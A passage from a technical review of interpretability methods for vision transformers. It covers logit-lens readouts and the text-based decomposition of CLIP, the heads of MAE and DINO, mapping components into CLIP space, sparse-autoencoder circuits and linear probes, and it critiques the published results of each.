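Such a readout can fail in more ways than CLIP's. $K$ was trained to find useful tokens among the final states, so at an earlier layer the head may weight the wrong patches even if $V$ would work well on the right ones. Comparing the results from the learned weights with those from a plain average over the tokens would help show whether the weights are at fault. A single patch can also go through the head alone. Its weight is then 1, so only $V$ and the later steps affect the result, but the head never received such an input in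 training.

### The final embedding as a sum

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, ask how the final embedding comes about, instead of what an earlier state would give if the model stopped there. Because every block adds to the residual stream, and the projection is linear, the embedding is a sum:

$$M_{\text{image}}(I) = P z^0_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{\ell} P\,[\mathrm{Attention}^\ell]_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{\ell} P\,[\mathrm{MLP}^\ell]_{\text{cls}}$$

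The attention terms split further. A head $h$ in block $\ell$ takes each token $i$, multiplies it by the head's value and output matrices, and weights it by the attention $\alpha_i^{\ell,h}$ that the class token pays to it. Each of these pieces, after projection, is a vector $c_{i,\ell,h}$ in the caption space:

$$c_{i,\ell,h} = P\,\alpha_i^{\ell,h}\, W_{VO}^{\ell,h}\, z_i^{\ell-1}$$

ViT-L/14 has 24 blocks, 16 heads per block and 257 tokens, so one image has 98,688 such vectors. Summing them over tokens gives the contribution of each head, and summing them over blocks and heads gives the contribution of each image position. The dot product of any of these sums with a caption embedding measures how much that sum moves the image embedding toward the caption.

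The final normalisation isn't linear, so it can't simply be applied to each term separately. Gandelsman and colleagues take the mean and standard deviation of the image's actual final state and hold them fixed. The normalisation then only scales each entry by a known amount and adds a constant. They fold the scaling into $P$ and divide the constant equally among the terms, so the sum still equals the real embedding.

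### Which layers write into the embedding directly

Gandelsman and colleagues used mean-ablation to find the terms that matter. They replaced a component's term in the sum with its average over the ImageNet validation set, which removes image-specific information, and measured how far zero-shot accuracy fell. Later blocks still received the component's original output. The models were three OpenCLIP encoders, open reproductions of CLIP trained on two billion image-text pairs.

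| Accuracy (%) | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 70.22 | 75.25 | 77.95 |
| All MLP terms averaged | 67.04 | 74.12 | 76.30 |

The MLPs together account for only one to three points of accuracy. Attention matters much more, but only late in the network. Averaging every attention layer except the last four barely changed the accuracy, but also averaging those four reduced it drastically. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration* repeated the comparison of component types on four CLIP transformers and also found the largest drop for attention.

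Another ablation replaces what the class token gets from attending to itself with its average over images. This lowers accuracy by about one point in all three models, so the image-specific content of the embedding comes mostly from what the class token gets from the patch tokens in the last few blocks. The result agrees with the shuffling experiment on supervised transformers, in which swapping early class tokens between images had almost no effect.

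The MLPs and early attention layers may still be essential because they build the patch tokens that the last four attention layers use, and this ablation deliberately leaves that indirect contribution intact. Gandelsman and colleagues list the restriction to direct effects as a limitation of their study. The test also uses only ImageNet classes. If an early layer added information about a scene's lighting directly to the embedding, removing that information would barely change ImageNet accuracy.

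### The score of a state and the contribution of a component

Reading an intermediate state gives the score a caption would get if the model stopped at that layer, while the decomposition measures how much each component adds to the model's actual score. People easily confuse the two because both produce one number per layer and caption.

They differ in the following invented example. The caption embeddings are (1, 0, 0) for cat and (0, 1, 0) for dog, and the third coordinate is unrelated to both. The class token starts at zero and passes through three blocks, after which its lengths are 5, 7 and 11 respectively. The example omits projection and layer normalisation.

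| Block | Update | State after the block | Cat / dog score of the state | Contribution to the final cat / dog score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4, 0) | 0.60 / 0.80 | 0.27 / 0.36 |
| 2 | (3, −2, 3) | (6, 2, 3) | 0.86 / 0.29 | 0.27 / −0.18 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 6) | (6, 2, 9) | 0.55 / 0.18 | 0 / 0 |

After block 1 the readout favours "dog", yet blocks 1 and 2 contribute equally to the final cat score. Block 3 contributes nothing to either caption, but it lengthens the vector, so the cat score of the state falls from 0.86 to 0.55. A fall in the readout curve therefore does not necessarily mean that a block contributed negatively to the score.

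The numbers differ because the readout divides by the length of the current state, whereas a contribution divides by the length of the final one. As a result, only the contributions add up to the final score, apart from rounding. In a real CLIP model, the same difference arises in the layer normalisation. A logit-lens readout recomputes the mean and standard deviation at every layer, while Gandelsman and colleagues use those of the final state throughout.

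The ablation result therefore doesn't show how well early layers would classify. An early state could differ only slightly between images, but in a direction that separates cats from dogs. Normalisation would magnify this difference if we read the state directly. In the final sum, much larger terms from the late attention layers would outweigh it, so averaging it out across images would not reduce accuracy.

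Some studies also measure the cosine between a component's direction and a caption's embedding. Block 2's update has a cosine of 0.64 with "cat", and this would not change if the update were a hundred times smaller. *From What to How* (2025) uses the logit lens to compute such alignment scores for learned features of CLIP, and contrasts them with an attribution that includes how strongly a feature is active in a given image. Alignment helps identify what a component represents, but explaining why CLIP matched a particular image to a caption also requires the magnitude.

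### Labelling attention heads with text

A head's contribution is a vector in the caption space, so text can describe it. TextSpan, an algorithm by Gandelsman and colleagues, looks for a small set of sentences that accounts for how a head's output varies across images.

1. Collect the head's contributions for many images, and the embeddings of a large pool of candidate sentences. Project the sentence embeddings onto the space that the head's outputs span.
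2. For each sentence, take the dot product with the head's output for every image, and compute the variance of these numbers.
3. Select the sentence with the highest variance.
4. Subtract the direction of that sentence from all the head outputs and all the remaining sentences, so that the next choice has to explain something new. Return to step 2 until the set is large enough.

The pool had 3,498 sentences written by ChatGPT. The method found an obvious theme in several of the 64 heads in the last four blocks of ViT-L/14. For one head in layer 22, the top five sentences were "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle", "An oval", "Rectangular object" and "A sphere". Other heads matched sentences about colours, numbers of objects, letters of the alphabet or places. Many heads have no such theme. The sentences for one head in layer 21 were about a timekeeping mechanism, Canadian lakes, Andorra,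 a sports challenge and the Namib Desert. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that not every head has a clear role. They suggest that some heads may not have one, that the pool may lack the right sentences, or that some heads may only make sense together.

They replaced each of the 64 heads' outputs with its projection onto the head's selected sentences and averaged out everything else. With 60 sentences per head, zero-shot accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the intact model. They present this as compressing a 768-dimensional output into 60 text-interpretable dimensions. That overstates the achievement, because a head in ViT-L/14 works internally with vectors of 1,024 / 16 = 64 numbers, so its output varies in only about 64 dimensions. Almost any 60 independent directions within that space would preserve most of the output. Better evidence is that, at every pool size from 10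 to 60, the ChatGPT sentences gave higher accuracy than the same number of common English words or random vectors.

The labels also depend on the pool of sentences. After seeing the first results, Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for more sentences of the kinds they had found, such as colours and letters, which makes a head's top five look more uniform. The algorithm also ignores sign because it selects by variance, so a head labelled "An image with dogs" may push some images toward that sentence and others away from it.

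The geometry of the heads matters for zero-shot classification because which heads are useful depends on the captions. Suppose one head writes shape, another pattern and a third colour, and an image shows a striped blue circle. With the captions "a circle" and "a square", only the shape head separates the options, and variation from the other two can only make classification harder. With "a red shape" and "a blue shape", the colour head separates them instead. The image embedding is the same in both cases, since it adds all three contributions at the strengths learned in training. One might therefore adapt the model to a set of captions by rescaling the contributions of individual heads, or of directions within a head, without changing the weights.

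### Removing a misleading cue

Switching off a whole head is the crudest form of such rescaling, and it tests whether the labels are accurate. Gandelsman and colleagues used Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes photographs of water birds and land birds onto water or land backgrounds. Models tend to misclassify birds whose background doesn't match their type, so the standard score is accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the model does worst. They used the TextSpan labels to pick out by hand the heads concerned with location, then replaced each head's contribution with its average. For comparison, they did the same to ten random heads, five times, and reported the best result.

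| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 45.6 | 47.7 | 37.2 |
| Best of five random removals | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |
| Location heads removed | 57.5 | 72.9 | 43.3 |

For ViT-L/14 the gain is 25.2 points, compared with 10 for the best random removal. The labels clearly identified something that affects the model's decisions, which a list of plausible sentences alone couldn't have shown. In the other two models the advantage over random removal is only 5 to 6 points. The labels the paper prints in full are for ViT-L/14, whose result may be unusually favourable.

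### Maps of what the class token reads

Grouping the contributions by position gives one vector per patch. The dot product of this vector with a caption's embedding measures how much the patch contributes to the image's similarity to the caption. Gandelsman and colleagues turned these values into a map, subtracted the average map over all ImageNet class captions to remove effects the captions share, and applied a threshold to separate object from background. They tested the method on 4,276 ImageNet images in which people had outlined the objects.

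| Method | Pixels correct (%) | Mean overlap with the true regions (%) | Mean average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 65.67 | 43.83 | 76.05 |
| GradCAM | 70.27 | 44.50 | 70.30 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 69.21 | 47.47 | 78.29 |
| Decomposition | 75.21 | 54.50 | 81.61 |

The decomposition beat all six explanation methods in the comparison. The table shows the strongest of these. None of them were trained on outlined objects.

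These maps avoid the extrapolation behind the emoji maps of the supervised lens. Each patch token first goes through the value and output matrices of the attention heads, as it does when its content enters the class token in normal operation, so the projection receives the kind of input it was trained on. The maps don't show where a patch token got its content. By the last blocks, a patch of lawn that is bright in the map may be passing on information from the dog next to it.

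### How accuracy changes from layer to layer

Very few studies seem to have directly measured how well a CLIP image encoder classifies when we read each layer with the encoder's own projection. The closest results concern video, retrieval or trained readouts.

*LAYERSCOPE* (Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) applies each model's own normalisation, pooling and projection at every layer, with no extra training, and compares the result with text by cosine similarity. This is the text-embedding lens, extended to intermediate layers of the text encoder. For X-CLIP, a video extension of CLIP with 12 text layers and 12 video layers, the paper scores every pair of text and video layers from 0 to 1 on finding the right video for a description. The best pair was the last text layer with the second-to-last video layer. It scored 0.401 on the TUNA benchmark, compared with 0.333 for the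 model's normal output, and 0.415 on VATEX, compared with 0.395. Picking the best of 144 pairs after seeing the scores inflates the gain, but the same pair was best on both benchmarks, so the effect is probably real. In two contrastive audio-video models from the PE-AV family, the last of four video layers was always best.

For images, *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) likewise finds that CLIP's zero-shot retrieval improves mainly in the deepest layers. This suggests that the useful content becomes readable mostly in those layers rather than gradually through the network.

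Trained readouts can classify images more accurately from intermediate layers. *T-GEMS* (Presta, Stefanski and colleagues, 2026), which aims to save computation by stopping CLIP early, measures CIFAR-10 accuracy after each of the 12 blocks of ViT-B/32, using the average of all tokens instead of the class token. Classifying 1,000 test images by cosine similarity to 100 example images per class, without any text, gave 29% accuracy after block 1, 50% after block 6 and 76% after block 12. Training a small module for each block to map its state to the caption space raised accuracy to 41% after block 1 and 77% after block 6. Accuracy reached 92% after block 10, about the same as the full model with its own projection (91.3%).

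So by block 10 the states contain enough to separate ten classes as well as the full model does. But the modules learned from CIFAR-10 images paired with a caption for each class, so the figures don't show whether CLIP's own projection would find the same content. *Cascade-CLIP* (2024), a paper on labelling image regions, gives reason to doubt that it would. It reports that CLIP's intermediate features differ substantially from the last ones, and warns that merging the two directly may break the alignment with text. With a separate trained decoder for each group of blocks, the middle layers did match the caption embeddings well.

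The missing curve would take little work to produce because the Prisma library by Joseph and colleagues already saves intermediate states for CLIP models. The remaining steps are one normalisation, one matrix product and a comparison with fixed captions. Plotting the curve beside that of a trained readout on the same images and captions would show at which depths CLIP holds class information that its own projection can't yet extract.

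## Masked autoencoders and self-distilled encoders: reading models that have no class names

Masked autoencoders and DINO have no class names, unlike classifiers, which come with them, and CLIP, which lets the user write them. But both were trained with a head that reads the encoder's final states, so the logit lens can still apply that head to intermediate states. The output is an image for a masked autoencoder and a list of scores for unnamed categories for DINO. Nobody seems to have published this experiment for either model.

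### The pixel decoder of a masked autoencoder

The default decoder of He and colleagues has 8 blocks and a width of 512, half that of their ViT-L/16 encoder. A readout after encoder block $\ell$ would take five steps.

1. Hide 147 of the 196 patches, run the encoder on the other 49, and save their tokens after block $\ell$.
2. Skip the remaining encoder blocks, apply the encoder's final normalisation, and map each token from 1,024 numbers to 512.
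3. Fill the 147 empty positions with copies of one learned vector, the mask token, and add position vectors to all 196 tokens.
4. Run the full set through the decoder, whose attention layers carry information from the visible patches to the mask tokens.
5. Multiply each result by the output matrix to get 768 pixel values per patch, and arrange the patches as an image.

Only the hidden patches are worth scoring, because training computes the error on those patches alone. He and colleagues note that the output on visible patches looks worse. The readout also needs a masked image, because if the encoder receives all 196 patches, as it does in normal use, there are no mask tokens and the decoder's output is untrained at every position. A pixel readout therefore describes how the encoder processes a quarter of the image, which may differ from how it processes a whole one.

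The pictures could show what the decoder can infer at each depth. From an early state it might continue the grass around a dog, and from a later one it might supply the dog's missing leg. Blurry output is harder to interpret, because the training error is the squared difference from the true pixels. Suppose a hidden pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), given the visible patches. Predicting grey (0.5) gives an error of 0.25 every time, while always predicting black gives 0.5 on average. So the decoder does best by predicting grey even if the encoder has narrowed the options to two. Some reconstructions shown by He and colleagues differ from the original but are plausible, and the training error penalizes these too.

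One version of the model is trained to predict each patch's pixels after subtracting the patch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. To turn this output into an ordinary picture, we have to restore the mean and standard deviation of the hidden patches, which we can only get from the original image. Some of the colour and brightness in the picture therefore comes from the original and is not evidence about the encoder.

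The bigger problem is that this decoder is a transformer with eight blocks, whereas a supervised model's class head is a single matrix. A good reconstruction from an early layer could therefore come largely from the decoder's own computation. A bad reconstruction doesn't show that the layer lacks information, because the encoder computes its late states from its early ones, so the early states must contain everything about the image that the late states do. A curve of pixel error against depth would mostly measure how closely each layer matches the format the decoder was trained on. Feeding the decoder tokens from a different image would at least show how much of the score it can get without the right input.

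The curve would also depend on the depth of the decoder. He and colleagues found that a linear probe on the encoder's output reached 73.5% on ImageNet with an eight-block decoder but only 65.5% with a one-block decoder. They explain that the last layers of an autoencoder specialise in reconstruction, so a deep enough decoder can do this work instead of the encoder. Two encoders could therefore give different pixel curves just because they were trained with decoders of different depths.

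The closest existing work is CrossMAE, a redesigned masked autoencoder from *Rethinking Patch Dependence for Masked Autoencoders* (2024). In its decoder, masked patches attend to the encoder's tokens but not to each other, so the decoder can reconstruct each masked patch independently. In the basic version, every decoder block uses the output of the last encoder block, while a variant lets decoder blocks draw on different encoder layers. But CrossMAE's encoder and decoder are trained together, so we can't infer from it what an ordinary masked autoencoder's decoder would produce from layers it never received.

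The reconstruction contains no class names, however good it is. A person or a classifier may label it a dog, but the word then comes from that person or classifier. Without the decoder, there is no reconstruction to label. One could train a new decoder on the frozen encoder, but its output would also depend on the decoder's own training. *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026) does not use the decoder and looks for class structure directly in the token vectors of each encoder layer.

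### DINO's projection head

DINO's head works on the class token. Caron and colleagues describe its parts, and reading block $\ell$ with them would go as follows.

1. Take the class token after block $\ell$ and apply the encoder's final normalisation.
2. Pass it through a three-layer MLP, whose hidden layers have 2,048 units and whose output has 256.
3. Divide the result by its length.
4. Take the dot product with each of 65,536 learned vectors, called prototypes, to get one score per prototype.
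5. Subtract the centre, a running average of the teacher's scores, then divide by a temperature and apply a softmax.

Step 5 describes the teacher, whose temperature rises from 0.04 to 0.07 early in training. The student has a temperature of 0.1 and no centre. The experiment is feasible for DINO because Facebook Research's code page, *Self-Supervised Vision Transformers with DINO*, offers full checkpoints that include the projection heads of both networks. Each head should be used with its own encoder.

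Subtracting the centre can change which prototype ranks first. Suppose prototype A scores 0.6 on an image and prototype B scores 0.5, but their averages over all images are 0.5 and 0.1. After centring, A has 0.1 and B has 0.4, so B ranks first. At an earlier block the averages will probably be different, so the final layer's centre could favour some prototypes on every image, similar to the bias towards certain words that Belrose and colleagues found in language models. Computing a separate centre for each block would reduce this problem, but the readout would no longer be exactly the model's own head.

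This readout could show the block after which an image's top prototype stops changing, or the block where two images that start with the same prototype get different ones. It can't show what a prototype stands for, because DINO's training doesn't attach words to prototypes. An observer can name a prototype "goldfinch" if most of the images that score highest on it show goldfinches. But if those images all show small birds on branches, "goldfinch", "bird" and "branch" are equally good names.

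Many of the prototypes are also near-copies of each other. Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2024), in *On Partial Prototype Collapse in the DINO Family of Self-Supervised Methods*, grouped prototypes whose directions differ by less than about 13 degrees and counted the groups. Arteaga, Aasan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Prototypes Collapse*, applied the same threshold to more models. DINO-vMF is a variant of DINO, and iBOT and DINOv2 are successors that also train on patch tokens.

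| Model | Prototypes | Distinct prototypes | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-vMF, ViT-S/16 | 65,536 | 1,157 | Govindarajan and colleagues |
| DINO-vMF, ViT-B/16 | 65,536 | 939 | Govindarajan and colleagues |
| iBOT, ViT-B/16 | 8,192 | 875 | Govindarajan and colleagues |
| DINOv2, image-level head | 131,072 | 2,556 | Arteaga and colleagues |
| DINOv2, patch-level head | 131,072 | 110,201 | Arteaga and colleagues |

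The exact counts are uncertain, since Arteaga and colleagues found 3,057 distinct prototypes in an iBOT model, but the redundancy is large in every image-level head in the table. In DINO-vMF's ViT-B/16, each distinct prototype has about 70 copies on average. If the top prototype changes from number 5 to number 812 between two blocks, this may be a meaningless switch between copies. Copies also distort the probabilities, because a hundred identical prototypes together receive a hundred times the probability of a single prototype with the same score. Govindarajan and colleagues found that prototypes with more copies tend to attract more images. A readout should therefore merge the copies first and add up their probabilities.

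DINO applies its head only to the class token, so applying it to patches is the same kind of extrapolation as in the emoji maps of supervised models. iBOT uses one head for both the class token and the patch tokens, and DINOv2 has a separate head for patches. Maps of patch prototypes would therefore be closer to how these two models normally use their heads, at least at the last block.

This method doesn't work if a release contains only the encoder. Someone could train a new head on the frozen encoder, but its prototypes wouldn't be the ones that shaped the encoder, so we couldn't use them to find out which categories the model used in training. For DINOv2, Facebook Research also offers heads for depth estimation and for labelling image regions, and a vision head with a matching text model called dino.txt. These give readable output, but they were added later and had no part in DINOv2's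 own objective.

Even if we have DINO's projection head, we can't split a prototype's score among the attention heads the way Gandelsman and colleagues split CLIP's caption scores, because that requires a linear projection and the three-layer MLP in DINO's head isn't linear. The encoder's output before the MLP is still a sum of contributions, but each one is a vector without a label.

### Borrowing CLIP's vocabulary

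*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) labels these contributions by mapping them into CLIP's space. It covers DINO, DINOv2, the supervised models DeiT, Swin and MaxViT, and CLIP itself. It doesn't include a masked autoencoder, but the method should work on one because it needs only the encoder's final representation, not its training head.

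The first half of the method, RepDecompose, breaks the final representation $z$ into contributions. It works backwards from the output through the recorded computation, splitting each linear step into its terms and stopping at nonlinear steps. This gives $z = \sum_i c_i$, where $c_i$ is the direct effect of one attention head or MLP. For DINO and DINOv2, the analysis treats the 60 attention heads and 5 MLPs of the last five blocks as 65 separate components. Everything earlier goes into one remaining vector, so the labels describe only what these late components contribute directly to the output.

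The second half, CompAlign, fits a linear map $f_i$ for every component so that the mapped contributions add up to CLIP's embedding of the same image, $z_{\text{CLIP}}$. It minimises

$$1-\cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\; z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big) + \lambda \sum_i \lVert f_i^\top f_i - I\rVert$$

averaged over ImageNet images, without using their labels. The first term measures how far the sum points away from CLIP's embedding. The second penalises maps that stretch some directions more than others. Without it, a map could turn a head that mainly writes shape and slightly writes texture into one that seems to write mainly texture. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that a map preserves the order of all vector lengths only if it is a rotation or reflection, possibly with a uniform change of scale. Once the contributions are in CLIP's space, TextSpan or a comparison with chosen captions can label them.

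They tested the labels on DeiT, which has its own class head. They ran TextSpan on each component with DeiT's class vectors and took the top ten classes as the reference. Then they mapped the components to CLIP, repeated the procedure with CLIP's embeddings of the class names, and counted how many of the top ten classes matched the reference.

| Method | Share of labels that match | Mean cosine distance to CLIP |
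|---|---|---|
| One shared map | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| A map per component, no penalty | 0.155 | 0.18 |
| A map per component, with penalty | 0.185 | 0.17 |

Two random sets of ten classes out of 1,000 would match at a rate of about 0.01, so the labels agree far more often than chance. Yet fewer than two in ten are the same, for a model whose components we could have labelled without CLIP. The count treats "desk" and "dining table" as different, so some of the disagreements are probably near misses. The table also shows that the mapped vectors have an average cosine of 0.83 with CLIP's, but most of the labels differ, so a close fit to CLIP's embeddings doesn't guarantee accurate labels. This test requires class vectors, so it can't be run on models like DINO, for which the method is most useful.

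### Whether the labels describe the encoder or the map

A linear map can't add information about an image that the component lacks, but it can affect which name the component gets. If a DINO head responds to green backgrounds, and green backgrounds in ImageNet are often forests, the map can lower its error by pointing the head's output towards CLIP's direction for "forest". The label then reflects a correlation in the images used to fit the map, and it may be wrong for a green wall. Labels are even less reliable for properties that CLIP ignores, because fitting the map to CLIP doesn't penalize misrepresenting them.

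The maps can also divide the total between components in different ways, because the first term of the objective depends only on the sum. Suppose two heads both write the same number $s$, which measures how striped an image is, and CLIP's embedding contains $2s$. Multiplying the two outputs by 1 and 1 gives the right total, but so does multiplying them by 2 and 0, or by 3 and −1. In the last case, the second head would seem to respond negatively to stripes. The penalty favours 1 and 1 here, which is a good reason to include it, but it doesn't guarantee the right division in general. Balasubramanian and colleagues find that many components encode the same feature, so this situation is common.

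They argue that the specialisation belongs to the encoder, and their main evidence is an image search. They use the maps to choose a few components that matter for one property, such as pattern, and not for others. Then they add up these components' original contributions, without the maps, and look for images with a similar sum. For a leopard-print handbag, the pattern components return leopards, and the fabric components return other glossy bags. Since the search takes place in the encoder's own space, CLIP can't have produced the similarity between the handbag and the leopard. This is decent evidence that some combinations of components specialise. But they selected the pictures they show and tuned the number of components for each image, so it is hard to tell how often the label is right.

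A second test uses Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on mismatched backgrounds. Averaging out the ten components most associated with location, and not with birds, raised DINO's worst-group accuracy from 80.0% to 91.1% and DINOv2's from 96.7% to 97.8%. DINO's gain suggests that its location labels identify something real in the model. DINOv2's gain is weak evidence because its accuracy had little room to improve. The test compares the models only before and after the removal. Comparing this with the removal of random components would be more convincing, because random removal improved one of Gandelsman and colleagues' CLIP models by 10 points.

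Further checks would help separate the encoder's contribution to the labels from the map's. Both the fitting and the component scores used the ImageNet validation images, so one could repeat the scoring on new images. One could also fit the maps to an untrained encoder to see how sensible its labels look, or fit them to a second CLIP model and keep only the labels that both CLIP models agree on.

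### Features learned at every layer

Sparse autoencoders need neither the model's head nor another model's vocabulary. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trains one on the residual stream at each layer of a supervised ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP. For a state $x$, it computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

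TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and sets the rest to zero. Each remaining entry is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction this feature adds to the state. Training minimizes the difference between $\hat{x}$ and $x$. The study kept only autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance.

Here the words come from annotators, who looked at the images and patches that activated a feature most and described what they had in common. They did this for 200 features per layer, about 6,600 in total. One feature in layer 0 of the supervised ViT responds only to L-shaped corners that lie within a single patch, and one in layer 5 responds to the foreheads of various animals. Neither description would appear in an ImageNet head or a typical list of captions. As a check, raters, including 16 from outside the field, judged features and single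 neurons without knowing which was which. They found the features easier to interpret at every layer. Features in the middle layers, such as one for the narrow space between two objects, were the hardest to interpret.

The freedom from a fixed vocabulary has a price. Each layer has its own autoencoder, so feature 156 in layer 5 has nothing to do with feature 156 in layer 6, and we can't plot one feature's score across the network as we can for a class. The residual replacement model links features in adjacent layers instead. It estimates how much feature $u$ affects a final score $m$ through a feature $d$ in the next layer:

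$$I(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \;\nabla_u d \;(u - u')$$

The three factors are the effect of $d$ on the score, the effect of $u$ on $d$, and the difference between $u$ and its median over the dataset, $u'$. The method picks the $k$ most important features in the last layer, then the $k$ features in the previous layer that affect those most, and repeats this back to the start. The result is a circuit, a small network of features that should account for one prediction.

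The score $m$ is the logit of the target class minus the average logit. DINOv2 produces no class logits, so a circuit for it must explain the encoder together with an added classifier. Selecting features this way therefore requires class names, even though the features themselves do not.

The study tested the circuits on 1,500 ImageNet images. Faithfulness is the share of the class score that the circuit recovers. If the score is 2 with an empty circuit, 10 with the full model and 9 with the circuit, faithfulness is 7/8, or 87.5%. Necessity, which the paper reports as one minus completeness, is the share of the score lost by removing the circuit. Causality is the average drop in the circuit's later features after switching off its features in an earlier layer. All three are averages over circuits of different sizes.

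| Measure (%) | Circuit | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Faithfulness | Selected neurons | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Faithfulness | Selected features | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| Necessity | Random features | 78.1 | 90.1 | 84.4 |
| Necessity | Selected features | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| Causality | Random features | 35.6 | 33.9 | 31.1 |
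| Causality | Selected features | 54.5 | 54.8 | 53.8 |

Faithfulness is the strongest result. The selected features recover most of the class score in all three models, and their advantage over single neurons is largest in CLIP and DINOv2. The necessity figures are high, but removing random features already destroys 78% to 90% of the score. Causality is well above the random level, though the links between layers are clearly less complete than one might infer from the supervised model's 94%.

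Much of the faithfulness depends on how the gradients are computed. ViT gradients are noisy, and the DINOv2 circuits reached only 64.1% before this noise was corrected. The circuits can also include an error term for whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. This term has no name, but it can affect the prediction.

None of these measures tests the names annotators gave the features, because a circuit is equally faithful whether we call a feature "graffiti" or "feature 2371". The paper does test the name "graffiti" in the supervised ViT. ImageNet's freight cars often have graffiti, and the circuit for one such image contained a graffiti feature. The paper looked for misleading features like this one in seven classes and switched them off. The model's ability to tell images of the real object from images with only the misleading cue rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, while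 its accuracy fell by 0.1 points. Repeating the experiment on DINOv2 would help check whether the names given to its features are as reliable.

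## Trained probes and translators: what they add and what they can invent

Researchers usually get class names from an encoder that has none by training a small classifier on its frozen states. This requires only labelled images and works at any layer, whatever the encoder's training objective. But the classifier's accuracy depends on both the information in the layer and what the classifier learned from the labels, and it is often hard to tell the two apart.

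### What each readout learns

A linear probe takes the state $h_\ell$ of one token at one layer and computes

$$\hat y = \mathrm{softmax}(W_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training adjusts the probe's weights $W_\ell$ and biases $b_\ell$ to predict human-given labels while the encoder stays fixed. The labels can be classes, colours, positions or anything else people can annotate. With 1,000 classes and states of 768 numbers, each layer's $W_\ell$ has 768,000 entries. A high score on new images means that some weighted sums of the state's entries separate the labels.

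An attentive probe takes all the patch tokens as input. It learns two things from the labels: a query vector that sets each patch's weight, much like SigLIP's pooling head, and a linear classifier for the weighted sum. A high score means that some patches contain a class signal and that the probe can identify them by their content. A plain average would dilute a class signal that is in only three of 196 patches.

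Nearest-neighbour classification requires no training. It stores the states of labelled images and gives a new image the most common label among, say, the 20 stored states most similar to its own. A high score means that images of the same class lie close together overall, which is harder to achieve than linear separation. If classes differ only slightly, in one of a state's 768 entries, a linear probe can rely on that entry alone, but the similarity mostly depends on the other 767. As Belrose and colleagues recount, Baldock and colleagues (2021) used this method on the intermediate layers of image classifiers to find the depth at which an image's prediction stops changing. Images whose predictions settled in later layers also tended to be learned later in training.

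The tuned lens translator needs no labels because it is trained to match the model's own final output. A high score therefore means that we can predict the model's answer from the state, whether or not that answer is right.

### Extractable information and information the head can use

A probe measures whether a classifier can extract some information from a state, while the logit lens measures whether that information is already in the form the model's head uses.

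In an invented model that tells cats from dogs, the class token has three numbers, and the head uses only the first, which is positive for cat and negative for dog. At layer 6, one of the three numbers is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the other two are 0. The later layers add the second number to the first and ignore the third. They also collect the class from the patch tokens, so the final answer is always right. A linear probe trained on layer 6 is right every time, whichever number holds the class. The logit lens is right only if the first number holds it, and otherwise returns a tie. If the third number holds the class, the probe has found information that the model never uses.

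Vilas and colleagues looked for such a gap in ViT-B/32. They trained a separate linear classifier for every token position and layer, using ten example images per class. In some inner layers, these probes were generally more accurate than the model's own class head. They then scored each patch by how highly its probe ranked the correct class, deleted patches in score order, and measured the model's accuracy after each deletion. The probe scores did not significantly predict which patches mattered to the model's decision, but their importance scores based on the class head did.

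They take this as evidence that probes can pick up features irrelevant to the model's task. They may well be right, but the two scores differ in more than the classifier. The head-based score is a gradient that captures the effect of extra attention to a patch, while the probe score measures only how easily the class can be read from that patch. In a late layer, a patch of lawn may rank "dog" first because it has picked up information from the dog next to it, and deleting the lawn would then have little effect on the model's prediction. This would make any readability score a poor guide to importance, including one from the class head. A fairer test would rank patches by their plain class-head readings, or compute the same gradient through the probes.

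The experiment also covers only one model, and ten images per class is not much for fitting 768 weights per class. Since every position has its own probe, some of the differences between patches may come from how well each probe was fitted. The result is a good reason not to treat probe accuracy as evidence of use, but it doesn't show how often probes are accurate on information the model doesn't use. A class-head reading doesn't establish use either, as the shuffling experiment in *Lab Note* showed for early class tokens.

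### Class token or patches

In *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing*, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained probes on the last layer of four frozen encoders. The CUB dataset contains photographs of 200 bird species, and the Cars dataset contains photographs of car models. BEiT's pre-training task is to predict codes for hidden patches.

| Frozen encoder | CUB, class token (%) | CUB, averaged patches (%) | Cars, class token (%) | Cars, averaged patches (%) |
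|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 28.88 | 19.40 | 16.64 | 17.62 |
| BEiT | 80.80 | 88.27 | 57.28 | 76.41 |
| Supervised ViT | 85.45 | 85.14 | 57.01 | 56.89 |
| DINOv2 | 89.49 | 68.55 | 87.54 | 75.13 |

On the CUB bird dataset, DINOv2 scores almost 9 points higher than BEiT with the class token but almost 20 points lower with the averaged patches. The two encoders are nearly equal when each gets its better readout (89.49% and 88.27%), so using only one of these readouts would give the wrong answer about which encoder separates bird species better.

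Wang and Zhang count BEiT as self-supervised, but their checkpoint's name ends in "ft22k", which indicates that it was also fine-tuned on the labels of the larger ImageNet. If the classifier in that step used the averaged patches, the fine-tuning alone could explain why BEiT does better with patches. The BEiT row is therefore weak evidence about what masked pre-training does to the tokens.

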